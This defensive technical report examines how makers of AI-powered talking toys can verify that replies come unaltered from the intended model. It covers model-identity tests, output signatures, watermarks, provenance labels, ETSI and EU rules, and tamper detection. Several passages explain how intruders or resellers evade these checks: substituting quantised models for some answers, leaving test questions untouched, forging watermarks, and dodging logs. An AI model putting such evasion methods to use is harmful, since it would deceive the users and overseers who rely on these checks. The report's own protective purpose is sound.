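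It is less certain which model was answering instead. At two services, the model offered as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small should do much worse, so those services probably used a different model for at least some requests.

Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions averaged 36.95% there, compared with 83.82% at Google. The team suspects that the services used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. Price had no measurable relation to quality.

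Subtle substitutions are harder to spot. A provider can save memory by quantising a model, which means rounding its numbers. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, and the programs were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one.

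A statistical test does somewhat better. The tester collects answers to the same questions from the official model and from the suspect service. Let $k(x,y)$ be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test computes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are official answers and $y$ and $y'$ are suspect ones. If answers from the same source agree at 30 positions on average and answers from different sources at 22, the result is $30+30-44=16$. If both sources are the same model, it should be close to zero. To judge whether 16 is large, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles many times and sees how often chance produces a gap that big.

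A provider can defeat this test by using a rounded model for only some of its answers. When 20% of answers came from a rounded model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest service.

Token probabilities are better evidence. At each step a model calculates how likely every possible next token is, and some providers return part of that list. A tester with a copy of the same model can compare the numbers, which change noticeably even after rounding. The test needs that copy, so it can't be used on GPT or Claude. Of the 11 providers the team listed in March 2025, four returned no probabilities, and the rest returned between one and 20 at each step.

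All of these methods examine the model, so they will catch an intruder in the backend who leaves the model alone and edits its replies afterwards only by luck. If the intruder alters one reply in 1,000 and a tester sends 100 questions, the chance of getting at least one altered reply is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. The intruder can also recognise well-known test questions and leave those answers alone. The tests need few questions, though. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 before using a service, then a few more every day or every few thousand requests.

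### The ellipse in a model's outputs

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found a mark that almost every language model leaves without anyone adding it (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). Near the end of its calculation, a model has a list of $d$ numbers, which it rescales so that their squares add up to 1. The rescaled lists all lie on a sphere. The model then multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for each token, which stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own table and so its own ellipse.

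Two dimensions are enough to see how the check works. Suppose the last step multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 2. The list $(0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1 and becomes $(1.8, 1.6)$. A checker who knows the ellipse undoes the stretching:

$$\left(\tfrac{1.8}{3}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{1.6}{2}\right)^2=0.36+0.64=1.$$

The same scores give about 2.76 for another model, with factors 4 and 1, so that model can't have produced them. In tests on four open models, the scores were always several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other. The method could also tell the finished version of one model from a version saved shortly before.

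A forger using the known methods first has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The ellipse has $d(d+3)/2$ unknowns, so a model with $d=4096$ requires about 8.4 million outputs. The researchers worked out the ellipse for a model with one million parameters and $d=64$, but could not do it for models of the size that companies sell. They estimated that the queries would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's price.

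The calculation would then take thousands of years for the larger model, because the time grows with $d^6$, so doubling $d$ multiplies it by 64. The researchers extrapolated their estimate of the time from runs with $d$ up to 256 and call it a rough guide. They also say that the difficulty falls far short of what cryptographers expect of a signature, and that a shortcut may exist.

The ellipse is better suited to settling disputes than to protecting a reply in transit. The check requires the probabilities, which providers rarely give out. It also requires the ellipse, and anyone who knows the ellipse can forge outputs, just as anyone with the shared key of a message authentication code can forge messages. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the ellipse and decide whether a harmful reply came from the provider's model.

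Even then, the method checks each step separately. It shows that the model once produced these scores, but not that it produced them in this order or in answer to this question, so an attacker could assemble a sentence from genuine steps saved from other conversations.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only the order in which a model ranks the possible next tokens, not their probabilities. The check works because any one model can produce only a tiny share of all possible orders. The paper proves that building a fake model with the same set of orders is computationally hard in the worst case. It is not known whether an attacker could forge a single output, which is all that response injection takes, under either this check or the earlier one that uses probabilities.

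The new method also needs a lot of data. To tell an open model from its own fine-tuned version, the team needed the top 2,481 tokens of a ranking, which at four bytes each is about 10 kilobytes for every token of the reply.

### Signed labels on media files

Provenance labels let people find out how a picture, recording or text was made. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

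A C2PA manifest is a signed record attached to a file. It contains statements about the file, for example that an AI system generated it, along with a hash of the content and the signer's certificate. A program that edits the file can add a new manifest that refers to the old one, similar to a receipt in AEX. If someone changes the sound without adding a new manifest, the hash no longer matches the file.

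Anyone can remove a manifest, though, and many programs do so by accident when they convert or upload a file, so you can learn very little from a missing manifest on the open internet. The maker of a talking bear, however, can program it to refuse any recording without a manifest from the right signer. That would suit stored stories and songs. For live speech, signing each second of sound does the same job with less data, since a manifest usually takes several kilobytes and a second of compressed speech takes about two.

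An intruder in the backend who can send files to the program that signs manifests will get a valid manifest for any recording. The signing key needs the same protection as a firmware key.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text is easy to copy without any attached record, so researchers have looked for ways to put the mark into the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the standard example in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a program uses a hash of the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then raises the scores of the green words a little, so the model picks them more often. (Strictly, the method works on tokens.)

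The detector doesn't need the model. It repeats the division and counts the green words. Ordinary text of $T$ words should have about $T/2$ of them, and if it has $G$, the detector computes

$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

About one unmarked text in 30,000 has a value above 4 by chance. The table shows how editing affects a 200-word reply on average, assuming the watermark makes 75% of the words green.

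| What happens to the reply | Green words | $z$ | Watermark found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 of 200 | 7.1 | Yes |
| One word changed | 149.5 of 200 | 7.0 | Yes |
| A false sentence of ten words added | 155 of 210 | 6.9 | Yes |
| 30% of the words replaced | 124.5 of 200 | 3.5 | No |
| Half of the words replaced | 112.5 of 200 | 1.8 | No |
| Whole reply replaced with ordinary text | 100 of 200 | 0 | No |

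Replacing a word affects two colours, its own and the next word's, so heavy editing quickly weakens the watermark. Light editing barely affects it, so if an intruder changed "No" to "Yes" in an answer about berries, a reader who relied on the watermark would be falsely reassured.

A missing mark can reveal a crude replacement if the reply is long and the genuine assistant always marks its text. A bear's replies are too short for this. A 20-word reply with 15 green words has a $z$ of only 2.2, so the detector would miss the mark even on genuine replies.

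An intruder can also get watermarked text, most simply by having the same assistant write or repeat the words. Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that an outsider could learn enough about such watermarks to forge them for less than $50 in queries. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may use the same watermark for several models, so even a genuine watermark doesn't identify which model wrote the text.

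Speech watermarks add a faint signal that software can detect but listeners can't hear. AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta released in 2024, scores each tiny slice of a recording, so its detector could show where an intruder had spliced an unmarked sentence into marked speech. But an intruder who sends text to the maker's own speech service gets marked speech back, and anyone can add AudioSeal's standard mark because its software is public. Noise and re-recording can also weaken the signal. The watermark adds little for a toy that can check a signature.

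### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some of this labelling. It divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, who use them in their work.

- Providers must design a system that talks to people so that they know it is an AI system, unless that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. A four-year-old with a talking bear is hardly that.
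- Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The mark has to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. There is an exception for tools that only assist with ordinary editing.
- Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

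These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment covered in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), came into force on 27 July. It gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August extra time to add the machine-readable marks, but that extension ended on 2 December 2026.

The marking duty in Article 50 concerns whether content is artificial, so an injected sentence that another AI system wrote and marked would satisfy it as well as the genuine reply does. A toy maker that complies fully still needs another way to detect tampering.

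| Evidence | Question it answers | What an intruder in the backend can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response signature | Did this issuer sign these exact words, in answer to this request? | Change the instructions so that the issuer signs a bad reply, or withhold replies | A millisecond or two per reply, but the provider has to offer it |
| Remote attestation | What software is running at the other end of the connection? | Feed the program bad material, get a bad release approved, or change replies after the protected connection ends | About 3% of capacity under load in one test, plus published software and constant upkeep |
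| Model identity tests | Is the expected model answering? | Edit some replies after the model has written them, and leave test questions alone | A few dozen questions, repeated regularly |
| C2PA manifests and watermarks | Did an AI system make this, and who labelled it? | Have the maker's own service mark the injected words, or change a few words of watermarked text | Little per reply, but a watermark needs long texts to work |

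## Assessing a product against the baseline standards and laws

Few parents can test a toy's Bluetooth connection or read a signed report from a server, so they rely on someone else having checked the toy against a published list of requirements. For consumer devices in Europe, that list is usually EN 303 645, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Several laws have some of the same requirements, but most of them barely address who may control what a toy says.

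### What EN 303 645 applies to

ETSI adopted the current version, V3.1.3, on 11 September 2024. Countries that use ETSI's standards had until 30 June 2025 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standard, according to the Austrian edition, OVE's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024).

ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* covers consumer devices that connect to a network, including children's toys, baby monitors, smart speakers and home assistants. It defines a device's associated services as the online services the device typically needs, such as mobile apps, cloud storage and other companies' programming interfaces. A rented language model therefore seems to count as one. A service that the owner chooses to add does not, so if a FoloToy owner switches to a different model, the standard probably doesn't cover that model.

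ETSI's standard is meant only to stop "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", such as easily guessed passwords. It doesn't cover prolonged or sophisticated attacks, or those that need long physical access to the device. Compliance is voluntary, as *Consumer IoT* from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) notes, unless a law or a large customer requires it.

From group 5.2 onwards, the provision numbers below come from TS 103 645 V3.1.1, which ETSI published in January 2024 with the same group headings. Anyone writing a formal assessment should check the wording against V3.1.3, since ETSI may have changed details between the two versions.

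### "Shall" and "should"

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A maker can leave out a recommendation, but provision 5.0-1 requires it to record a reason for each one. Acceptable reasons include too little battery power or bandwidth, or a measure that doesn't fit the risk. The maker may publish this record or keep it on file. An assessor should ask for it first, because it lists every recommendation the maker decided not to follow.

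The provisions fall into 13 groups:

| Group | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 No universal default passwords | 5 | 1 |
| 5.2 A way to handle reports of vulnerabilities | 1 | 2 |
| 5.3 Keeping software updated | 7 | 12 |
| 5.4 Secure storage of keys and passwords | 4 | 0 |
| 5.5 Secure communication | 4 | 4 |
| 5.6 Fewest possible exposed interfaces | 3 | 7 |
| 5.7 Software integrity | 0 | 2 |
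| 5.8 Security of personal data | 2 | 1 |
| 5.9 Resilience to outages | 0 | 3 |
| 5.10 Examining telemetry | 0 | 1 |
| 5.11 Easy deletion of user data | 1 | 3 |
| 5.12 Easy installation and maintenance | 0 | 3 |
| 5.13 Checking input | 2 | 0 |

This makes 29 requirements and 39 recommendations. Provision 5.0-1 and a separate clause on data protection bring the totals to 36 and 42. Pandza and Meister (2020) counted 33 and 35 in that year's edition. ETSI expects to turn recommendations into requirements as products improve, but so far it has mostly added recommendations. A toy can meet every requirement without checking its own software when it starts, because nothing in group 5.7 is mandatory.

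Many provisions apply only if the device has a certain feature. My Friend Cayla let any phone connect without a password, so the rules on passwords would not have applied to it. ETSI also doesn't count standard pairing codes as machine-to-machine passwords, so the default PIN in older Bluetooth pairing doesn't breach provision 5.1-1.

### How testers apply it

The 135-page test specification TS 103 701, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), gives test cases and assessment criteria for every provision. The maker fills in a form stating which provisions the device meets, and a second document describing its interfaces, keys and update process. The tester checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision, and then whether the device matches the description.

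Makers can run these tests on their own products or pay a laboratory to do it, and companies that buy devices can run them too (ETSI, 2021). A claim that a toy "complies with EN 303 645" may therefore rest entirely on tests run by the maker's own staff. The tests also need only basic effort, and ETSI leaves out highly targeted attacks and invasive analysis of the hardware and software.

The 2021 edition of the tests follows the 2020 edition of the requirements. ETSI has since replaced some provisions with new ones, whose numbers end in a letter, such as 5.13-1B. An assessor who uses the 2021 tests has to adapt them to the new provisions.

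### An assessment of an invented toy

Pippin is a fictional talking toy rabbit for children aged four and over. It connects over Wi-Fi to its maker's backend, which sends each question through a hosted gateway to a rented language model. Parents set it up with a phone app over Bluetooth. The table covers the seven areas that matter most for protecting what Pippin says.

| Area | Provision | Evidence the assessor asks for | Typical failure | Result for Pippin |
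|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 5.1-1 (shall): unique to the device or chosen by the user. 5.1-5 (shall): guessing must be impracticable | Two new units, the factory's method for making passwords, a test with repeated wrong guesses | Every box contains the same password, or the password follows from the Wi-Fi name | Met. Each box contains a random code, and the toy locks after five wrong guesses |
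| Updates | 5.3-10 (shall): the device verifies that each update is authentic and unaltered | A description of the check, and the toy's response to altered files | The toy installs whatever arrives | Met. The toy downloads updates over TLS, but doesn't check a signature |
| Secure communication | 5.5-1 (shall): best-practice cryptography. 5.5-4 (should): no access to functions without authentication | Recorded traffic, and an attempt to connect from a stranger's phone | The Wi-Fi link is encrypted and the Bluetooth link is open | 5.5-1 met. 5.5-4 not met: any nearby phone can pair and play a sound. The maker's recorded reason is the short range |
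| Exposed interfaces | 5.6-1 (shall): unused interfaces are off. 5.6-4A (shall): debug interfaces are off or protected | A list of every interface with its purpose, and a scan to compare with it | An interface for developers still works in the toys on sale | Not met. A Bluetooth update service from the development stage still answers |
| Software integrity | 5.7-1 (should): the device checks its software at start-up. 5.7-2 (should): it alerts someone to changes | A unit with altered software, and a record of what it did | The toy starts as usual | Not met. The maker's recorded reason is that the chip can't do it |
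| Telemetry | 5.10-1 (should): if the maker collects usage data, it looks for security anomalies | A recent alert, and the name of the person who dealt with it | The maker collects the data for marketing and nobody looks for attacks | Met. An engineer reviews failed logins and failed updates weekly |
| Input checking | 5.13-1B (shall): the device checks data arriving over a network for unexpected input | Test results for oversized and damaged files | A damaged sound file crashes the toy | Met. The toy discards files in the wrong format |

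Once the maker switches off the leftover Bluetooth service, Pippin meets every requirement in the table. A neighbour can still pair a phone and play sounds through the rabbit, an intruder on the update server can replace its software, and the gateway's operator can rewrite its answers. None of these attacks requires a breach of a mandatory provision.

Pippin passes ETSI provision 5.3-10 because it gets its updates over TLS. The provision requires a device to verify updates "via a trust relationship", and ETSI's note accepts a digital signature, an authenticated connection such as TLS, membership of a network that needs a password, or the user's confirmation. Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* shows why a signature is better. The firm found that someone could have attacked a toy robot's update server, swapped the software there and taken control of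 every robot. An authenticated connection wouldn't have protected these robots, since the bad file would have come from the genuine server. The developers fixed the flaws after Kaspersky reported them. An assessor should record which kind of trust relationship a toy uses.

### Which earlier failures the provisions would have caught

| Failure | Nearest provision | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
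| Toys that played sound from any nearby phone | 5.5-4 (should), and 5.5-1 (shall) where the link had no encryption | Partly. Encryption is a requirement, but checking whose phone is connecting is a recommendation |
| Shared default passwords on crosswalk buttons | 5.1-1 (shall) | Yes in principle, but the buttons aren't consumer devices |
| Ring accounts opened with reused passwords | 5.1-5 (shall) | Only partly. It limits guessing on the device, and the intruders used online accounts |
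| Bondu's staff console, open to any Google account | 5.2-3 (should) | Hardly. It recommends finding and fixing flaws in associated services, but sets no rules for staff access |
| Fisher-Price's bear, whose server accepted false claims of identity | 5.4-3 (shall) | Only for the credentials hidden in the toy's software |
| CloudPets' open databases | 5.2-3 (should) | Hardly, for the same reason as Bondu's console |
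| Malicious LiteLLM releases | 5.2-3 (should) | A list of components would have helped a maker find out that it was affected, but only afterwards |
| Gateways that altered replies | None that names the problem | No |

The crosswalk row needs a further qualification, because Provision 5.1-1 doesn't apply while a device is in its factory state. A consumer product could therefore ship with a shared password as long as set-up replaces it. Someone tampered with Denver's buttons while they were still in their bags. If the buttons had been consumer devices, a tester might have found nothing wrong.

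The provisions on passwords, updates and interfaces are fairly thorough, but few cover how a maker runs its servers, because ETSI wrote the standard as requirements for the device. ETSI's definition of a product includes its associated services, but a tester who has only the toy can check only what the toy does. ITPro's *Fisher Price Toys and childrens' watches can be hacked* describes how the web service behind Fisher-Price's bear let an attacker create or delete children's profiles, which such a test wouldn't necessarily have revealed.

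The data protection clause is a useful starting point for an assessor. Provision 6-1 requires the maker to tell consumers who processes their personal data, including any third parties, for what purpose and for how long. Children's questions are personal data if they can be linked to a child, so this disclosure ought to name the gateway. If the assessor finds a gateway in the backend's settings that the privacy policy doesn't mention, the maker has either overlooked a requirement or doesn't know what route its product's data takes.

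### Whether anything requires the toy's words to be authentic

No provision states that the content an associated service sends for a device to speak must be authentic. The standard uses the word "authenticity" for software updates and the keys that check them. A toy therefore has to verify its software updates, but has no explicit duty to verify what it is about to say to a child.

A defender of the standard would answer that the general provisions already cover this. Provision 5.5-1 requires the device to "use best practice cryptography to communicate securely", and no competent engineer would call a link secure if strangers could change what passes over it. Provision 5.8-2 requires strong encryption for sensitive personal data between the device and its services, and ETSI includes the content of communications in that category. ETSI notes that such encryption often also protects against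 changes. Provision 5.13-1B requires the device to check whatever arrives over a network. Bird & Bird's *European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes new standard on cybersecurity* shows that the 2019 version's rule on input also covered data "transferred via APIs or between networks and devices". The whole standard is also deliberately about outcomes, so a long list of particular things to protect would go against its design.

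This is a good argument for the last hop. A toy that accepted unencrypted sound from its server would fail 5.5-1, and an assessor should mark it as a failure without waiting for a more specific rule. But the gateway rewrites Pippin's answer before it reaches the maker's backend. The altered answer then travels to the rabbit over a secure TLS connection, so the product satisfies 5.5-1 and 5.8-2.

Input checking doesn't help either. ETSI includes it to prevent "system manipulations and failures", and gives the example of a temperature sensor that discards a reading outside the possible range. A recording of a calm voice telling a child that the berries are safe to eat has the right format, length and volume, so the rabbit's input checks have no basis for flagging it as unexpected.

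Buyers don't have to wait for ETSI to change the text. A shop chain or a school could add a clause of its own, for instance:

> The device shall play speech and carry out commands from an associated service only after verifying a digital signature by an issuer the manufacturer has named. The signature shall cover the content and its place in the conversation.

The clause requires a signature because if it accepted any "trust relationship", as 5.3-10 does, TLS would satisfy it and nothing would change. The maker can name its own backend as the issuer, so the clause doesn't depend on model providers signing their replies. In that case, it would stop a phone app or a storage service from changing the words, but not a gateway. A buyer worried about gateways would also have to ask for a direct connection to the provider.

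### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

ETSI has a separate baseline for AI models and systems, EN 304 223, whose first European edition dates from December 2025. Its requirements fall under 13 principles and cover a system from design to the end of its life, with separate duties for developers, the companies that operate the system, and those who look after its data.

EN 304 223 covers parts of the route that EN 303 645 barely addresses. It requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they pass on, so that others can check the files, and to log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect the model's behaviour. Such a log would have shown who edited Grok's instructions and when, though it wouldn't have prevented the edit. The standard also covers the supply chain and monitoring of the running system. An assessor of a talking toy should use EN 303 645 for the toy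 itself and EN 304 223 for the service behind it.

The principles in EN 304 223 are about protecting the system that produces the reply. None specifically covers proving to the recipient that a reply is the one the model produced, so neither standard specifically addresses a hostile gateway. A maker could reasonably read the supply-chain principle as requiring it to vet the gateway, but vetting an operator gives weaker protection than checking its output.

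### The 2025 audit of ten smart toys

The Mozilla Foundation hired the security firm 7ASecurity in 2025 to try to hack ten popular connected toys. According to the foundation's *Toys Data Security & Safety Report 2025*, the firm found that security and privacy problems were widespread. With many of the toys, an outsider could change what a child sees or hears, eavesdrop on the family or get hold of private information.

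The toys were the Amazon Fire Kids tablet, the Emo robot, the GoCube Edge puzzle, the Huawei Watch Kids 4, the Miko Mini robot, the PlayShifu Plugo Count learning game, the Powerup 4.0 paper aeroplane, the Sphero Mini ball, the TickTalk 5 watch and the Toniebox 1 audio player. Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025) lists only eight, omitting the Miko Mini and the Toniebox. Mozilla's own list is better to use, and the Miko Mini matters here because it holds conversations.

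Two of the findings concern speech directly:

- According to Axios, attackers could take over a toy's speakers and talk back to a child who was using an insecure Wi-Fi network.
- Nation.Africa's *Five risks you face if your child's toy can make recordings* reports that someone within Bluetooth range could make a toy play unexpected sounds, flash its lights or move erratically. In at least one case, the flaw could have led to a permanent takeover, which a family might not notice for days or weeks.

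Researchers demonstrated the same weaknesses on Cayla and the Furby eight or nine years earlier. Captain Compliance's *Smart Toy Security Report* adds that six of the ten toys had weaknesses in their servers or login controls. This figure deserves some caution because the company sells compliance services and was summarising Mozilla's report. If the figure is right, most of the toys had problems in the area that EN 303 645 covers least.

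The audit doesn't show how common such flaws are among toys in general, because 7ASecurity chose the ten for their popularity. Makers of popular toys presumably have more money to spend on security than most, so the average toy may well be worse. Most of the ten also have no AI assistant, so the findings are better evidence of whether strangers can reach a toy's loudspeaker than of what happens to a model's replies on the way to it.

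It also doesn't show that EN 303 645 is ineffective, because nobody has published a comparison of toys that follow it with toys that don't. It does show that having a free voluntary standard since 2020 wasn't enough. NCC Group's review of connected toys had already found that none of the toys' websites enforced a password policy, and all of them accepted the password "password". Group 5.1 of the standard wouldn't have changed that, because it allows any password the user chooses and applies to the device, not the website.

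A digital privacy expert who explained the findings for Mozilla advised parents to buy low-tech toys until the industry adopts regular outside audits. This is sensible advice for parents, but makers need to know which of these weaknesses are already illegal.

### What the law requires, and from when

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties that bear on a talking toy | Does it reach altered replies? |
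|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Passwords, a contact for security reports, a stated support period | No |
| EU radio equipment rules, with EN 18031 | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments | On the toy's own connections, mostly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 for product requirements | Security of the device and the maker's own online services | Probably, as far as the maker's own systems go |
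| EU Toy Safety Regulation | 1 August 2030 | A wider safety assessment, including children's mental health | Only indirectly |

**United Kingdom.** The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations apply to most consumer products that can connect to a network, including toys. Makers must use passwords that are unique to each product or chosen by the user, explain how to report a security problem, and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. These duties correspond to provisions 5.1-1, 5.1-2, 5.2-1 and 5.3-13 of EN 303 645. Every product needs a statement of compliance, and the maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

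The three duties are easy to check and hard to argue with, which is probably why the government started with them. They would not have protected the owners of Cayla, which had no password. Pippin's maker could sell it in London today with its neighbour problem, unsigned updates and unknown gateway without breaking this law.

**EU radio equipment.** Delegated Regulation 2022/30 added security requirements to the rules for products that contain a radio, including every toy with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The privacy rules expressly cover toys that can process personal data. The EU postponed the start date from 1 August 2024 to 1 August 2025.

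Makers use the standard EN 18031 to show compliance. Part 1 covers harm to networks, part 2 personal data and part 3 fraud. In January 2025 the European Commission accepted all three with restrictions. If a product lets users skip setting a password, or a toy's access controls don't ensure control by a parent or guardian, the maker can't rely on the standard alone, and a notified body (an officially recognised outside assessor) has to examine the product.

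EN 18031 is more explicit about tampering than ETSI's baseline. When a device communicates data that the standard protects, it must protect the data's integrity and authenticity and guard against replay. A reply that contains a child's name is personal data, so this requirement ought to cover it. It is less clear whether a reply about the moon is covered, but in practice a maker will use the same connection for both. The requirement covers only the connection between the toy and whatever is at the other end, so a toy can meet it even if a gateway changed the reply earlier.

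**Cyber Resilience Act.** Regulation 2024/2847 came into force on 10 December 2024, but most of it doesn't apply yet. Duties to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, and the product requirements follow on 11 December 2027. Priezkalns, a former telecoms risk manager, points out that makers will then need a policy for handling vulnerability reports or face fines or removal from the market. Commenting on the survey in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), he is concerned that so many makers still haven't adopted one, because doing so is quite simple.

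The Act comes closest to requiring what this route needs. Under its first annex, makers must protect commands, programs, settings and data (stored, in transit or being processed) from changes the user hasn't authorised. The Act also covers remote processing that the maker designed or is responsible for, if the product would lose a function without it. A talking rabbit needs its backend to speak, so the backend counts as part of the product. Bondu's open console and CloudPets' databases would both fall under the Act.

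The Act's application to the gateway and the rented model is less clear, because other companies designed them and sell them to everyone. Makers must take due care over components from others, but a general-purpose online service isn't clearly a component. An inspector could argue that a maker who sends a child's question through an unknown reseller has failed to protect the reply's integrity. The maker could reply that the measures only have to be appropriate to the risks. Much will depend on the detailed standards that European bodies have been writing for the Act.

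Connected toys that speak or film are on the Act's list of "important" products. Their makers may do their own assessment only if they fully apply an accepted standard or certification scheme. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

The date applies to each unit separately. If Pippin's design dates from 2025, a rabbit that the maker supplies to a shop in November 2027 doesn't have to meet the product requirements, but an identical one supplied in January 2028 does. A maker now designing a toy to sell for several years should therefore follow the stricter rules.

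**Toy safety.** Regulation 2025/2509 replaces the 2009 Toy Safety Directive. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 1 August 2030. Until then, toys can still go on sale under the 2009 directive, which lawmakers wrote with hazards such as small parts and toxic paint in mind. Under the new regulation, makers will have to consider risks to children's mental health as well as their physical health, and an intruder speaking to a child through a toy is plainly such a risk. Makers will also have to supply a digital product passport showing that the toy complies. The regulation leaves the technical side of security largely to other laws.

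### Rules in the United States

The United States has no close equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, and its rules for AI toys are scattered. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, a password unique to each unit satisfies that law. The Federal Trade Commission's amended children's privacy rule gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it, including a duty to keep a written security programme for children's data. The rule covers the integrity of that data as well as its secrecy, so it might cover a stranger's edits to a child's profile, but it contains nothing about what a toy says back.

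AI toys get more attention from politicians than in these laws. Axios reported that Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to the heads of six companies in December 2025, demanding answers about safeguards for children who use the toys. Such letters can embarrass a company into fixing a problem, as Miko's removal of its exposed audio files suggests, but they don't oblige anyone else to act.

In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, a bill to ban sales of toys with companion chatbots for four years. As introduced, it made no exception for secure products, so it would have banned even a toy that checked a signature on every word. Makers should check the bill's current status before shipping to California.

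## Detecting a tampered channel and recovering

Even a maker that does more than these rules require should expect a break-in at some point. The harm then depends on how long the intruder's words keep reaching children, so the maker needs a way to notice tampering and a rehearsed procedure for stopping it.

### Comparing what the model wrote with what the toy played

Four hashes per reply are enough to find a change and roughly locate it. Let $g$ be the hash of the text the model wrote, $t$ the hash of the text that reached the speech program, $a$ the hash of the sound that program made, and $p$ the hash of the sound the toy played. If nobody has interfered,

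$$t=g\ \wedge\ p=a.$$

If $t$ differs from $g$, the change happened before the speech program. If $p$ differs from $a$, it happened afterwards, for example in the maker's storage or in a phone app. The checking program should also search the toy's log for sounds with no matching reply, because an intruder may play words that no model produced.

The hash $g$ is the hardest to get. If the provider stores replies, a maker with its own account there can fetch them over a direct connection. A reseller's customer can't, because the replies belong to the reseller's account. Without $g$, the comparison starts where the reply enters the backend and misses anything a gateway changed earlier. *Your Agent Is Mine* found that attackers could evade a log of this kind, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* recounts. The comparison also misses prompt injection, because all the records agree. It fails too if an intruder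 has replaced the toy's software, because the toy can then report the expected hash while playing something else.

False alarms come mostly from harmless changes. The filter substitutes a stock sentence, the child interrupts, or a weak connection drops the last second. Suppose a maker's 10,000 toys each speak 30 replies a day. If 0.5% of these 300,000 replies fail to match for harmless reasons, the maker gets 1,500 mismatches a day, and nobody will investigate them all. The maker could raise an alarm only when the share doubles to 1%, but an intruder who altered 20 replies an hour would stay below that. Sounds with no matching reply should have their own, stricter alarm, because interruptions and dropped connections don't produce them.

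An intruder in the backend may also try to edit the records. An append-only log links its entries with a hash chain like the one for streamed replies. If the backend sends the newest hash to an outside company every minute, an intruder can rewrite only the last minute of entries unnoticed. The log can't detect an entry that was false when written, or an event that nobody recorded. It also raises a false alarm when a server crashes and restarts its chain in the wrong place.

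### Settings, test questions and complaints

Someone who edits the assistant's instructions doesn't have to alter any replies, so the four hashes of a reply still agree. To catch this, a separate program can hash the live instructions, filter rules and gateway settings every minute and alert the person on duty if a hash isn't on the approved list. The program can miss a change that lasts only 30 seconds, and it misses changes made by someone who can edit the list or by a hosted gateway's operator on its own servers. A planned change also triggers an alert if the new text reaches some servers before its approval is recorded.

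To check the whole route, the maker could keep ten toys in an office, registered as ordinary customers, and play each one a recorded question with a known answer every five minutes. If an intruder alters every reply, one of the toys will give a wrong answer almost at once. If the intruder alters 1% of replies at random, detection takes 100 questions on average, or 50 minutes. If the intruder alters only one family's replies, this test will not detect it.

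Suppose the model gets one test question in 1,000 wrong without any tampering. Ten toys ask 2,880 questions a day, so the maker gets about three false alarms daily. Raising the alarm only after two wrong answers in a row would cut that to about one a year if the errors were independent. They aren't quite, since a model that gets a question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again. The rule also makes an intruder who alters 1% of answers much harder to catch, because both answers would be altered only once in 10,000 questions, or about every three and a half days.

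Parents and other users will notice some tampering that automated checks miss, particularly if it is crude. They are less likely to notice an attack that leaves the assistant doing its job, which is why Luo and colleagues observe that such tampering can survive a real session. Most complaints will probably be false alarms about tampering, because the model itself wrote the offending words, as in Common Sense Media's tests. A support agent can sort the complaints quickly by looking up the four hashes for the toy at the time in question.

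### What a delay costs

The fleet of 10,000 toys speaks 300,000 replies a day, all of them during the one hour in which each child plays. Spread over the whole day, that gives

$$\frac{10{,}000\times30}{24}=12{,}500$$

replies an hour. If an intruder controls the channel, a two-hour delay exposes 25,000 replies and a ten-minute delay about 2,100. The two delays are roughly Bondu's, counted from the researchers' first email and from their full report.

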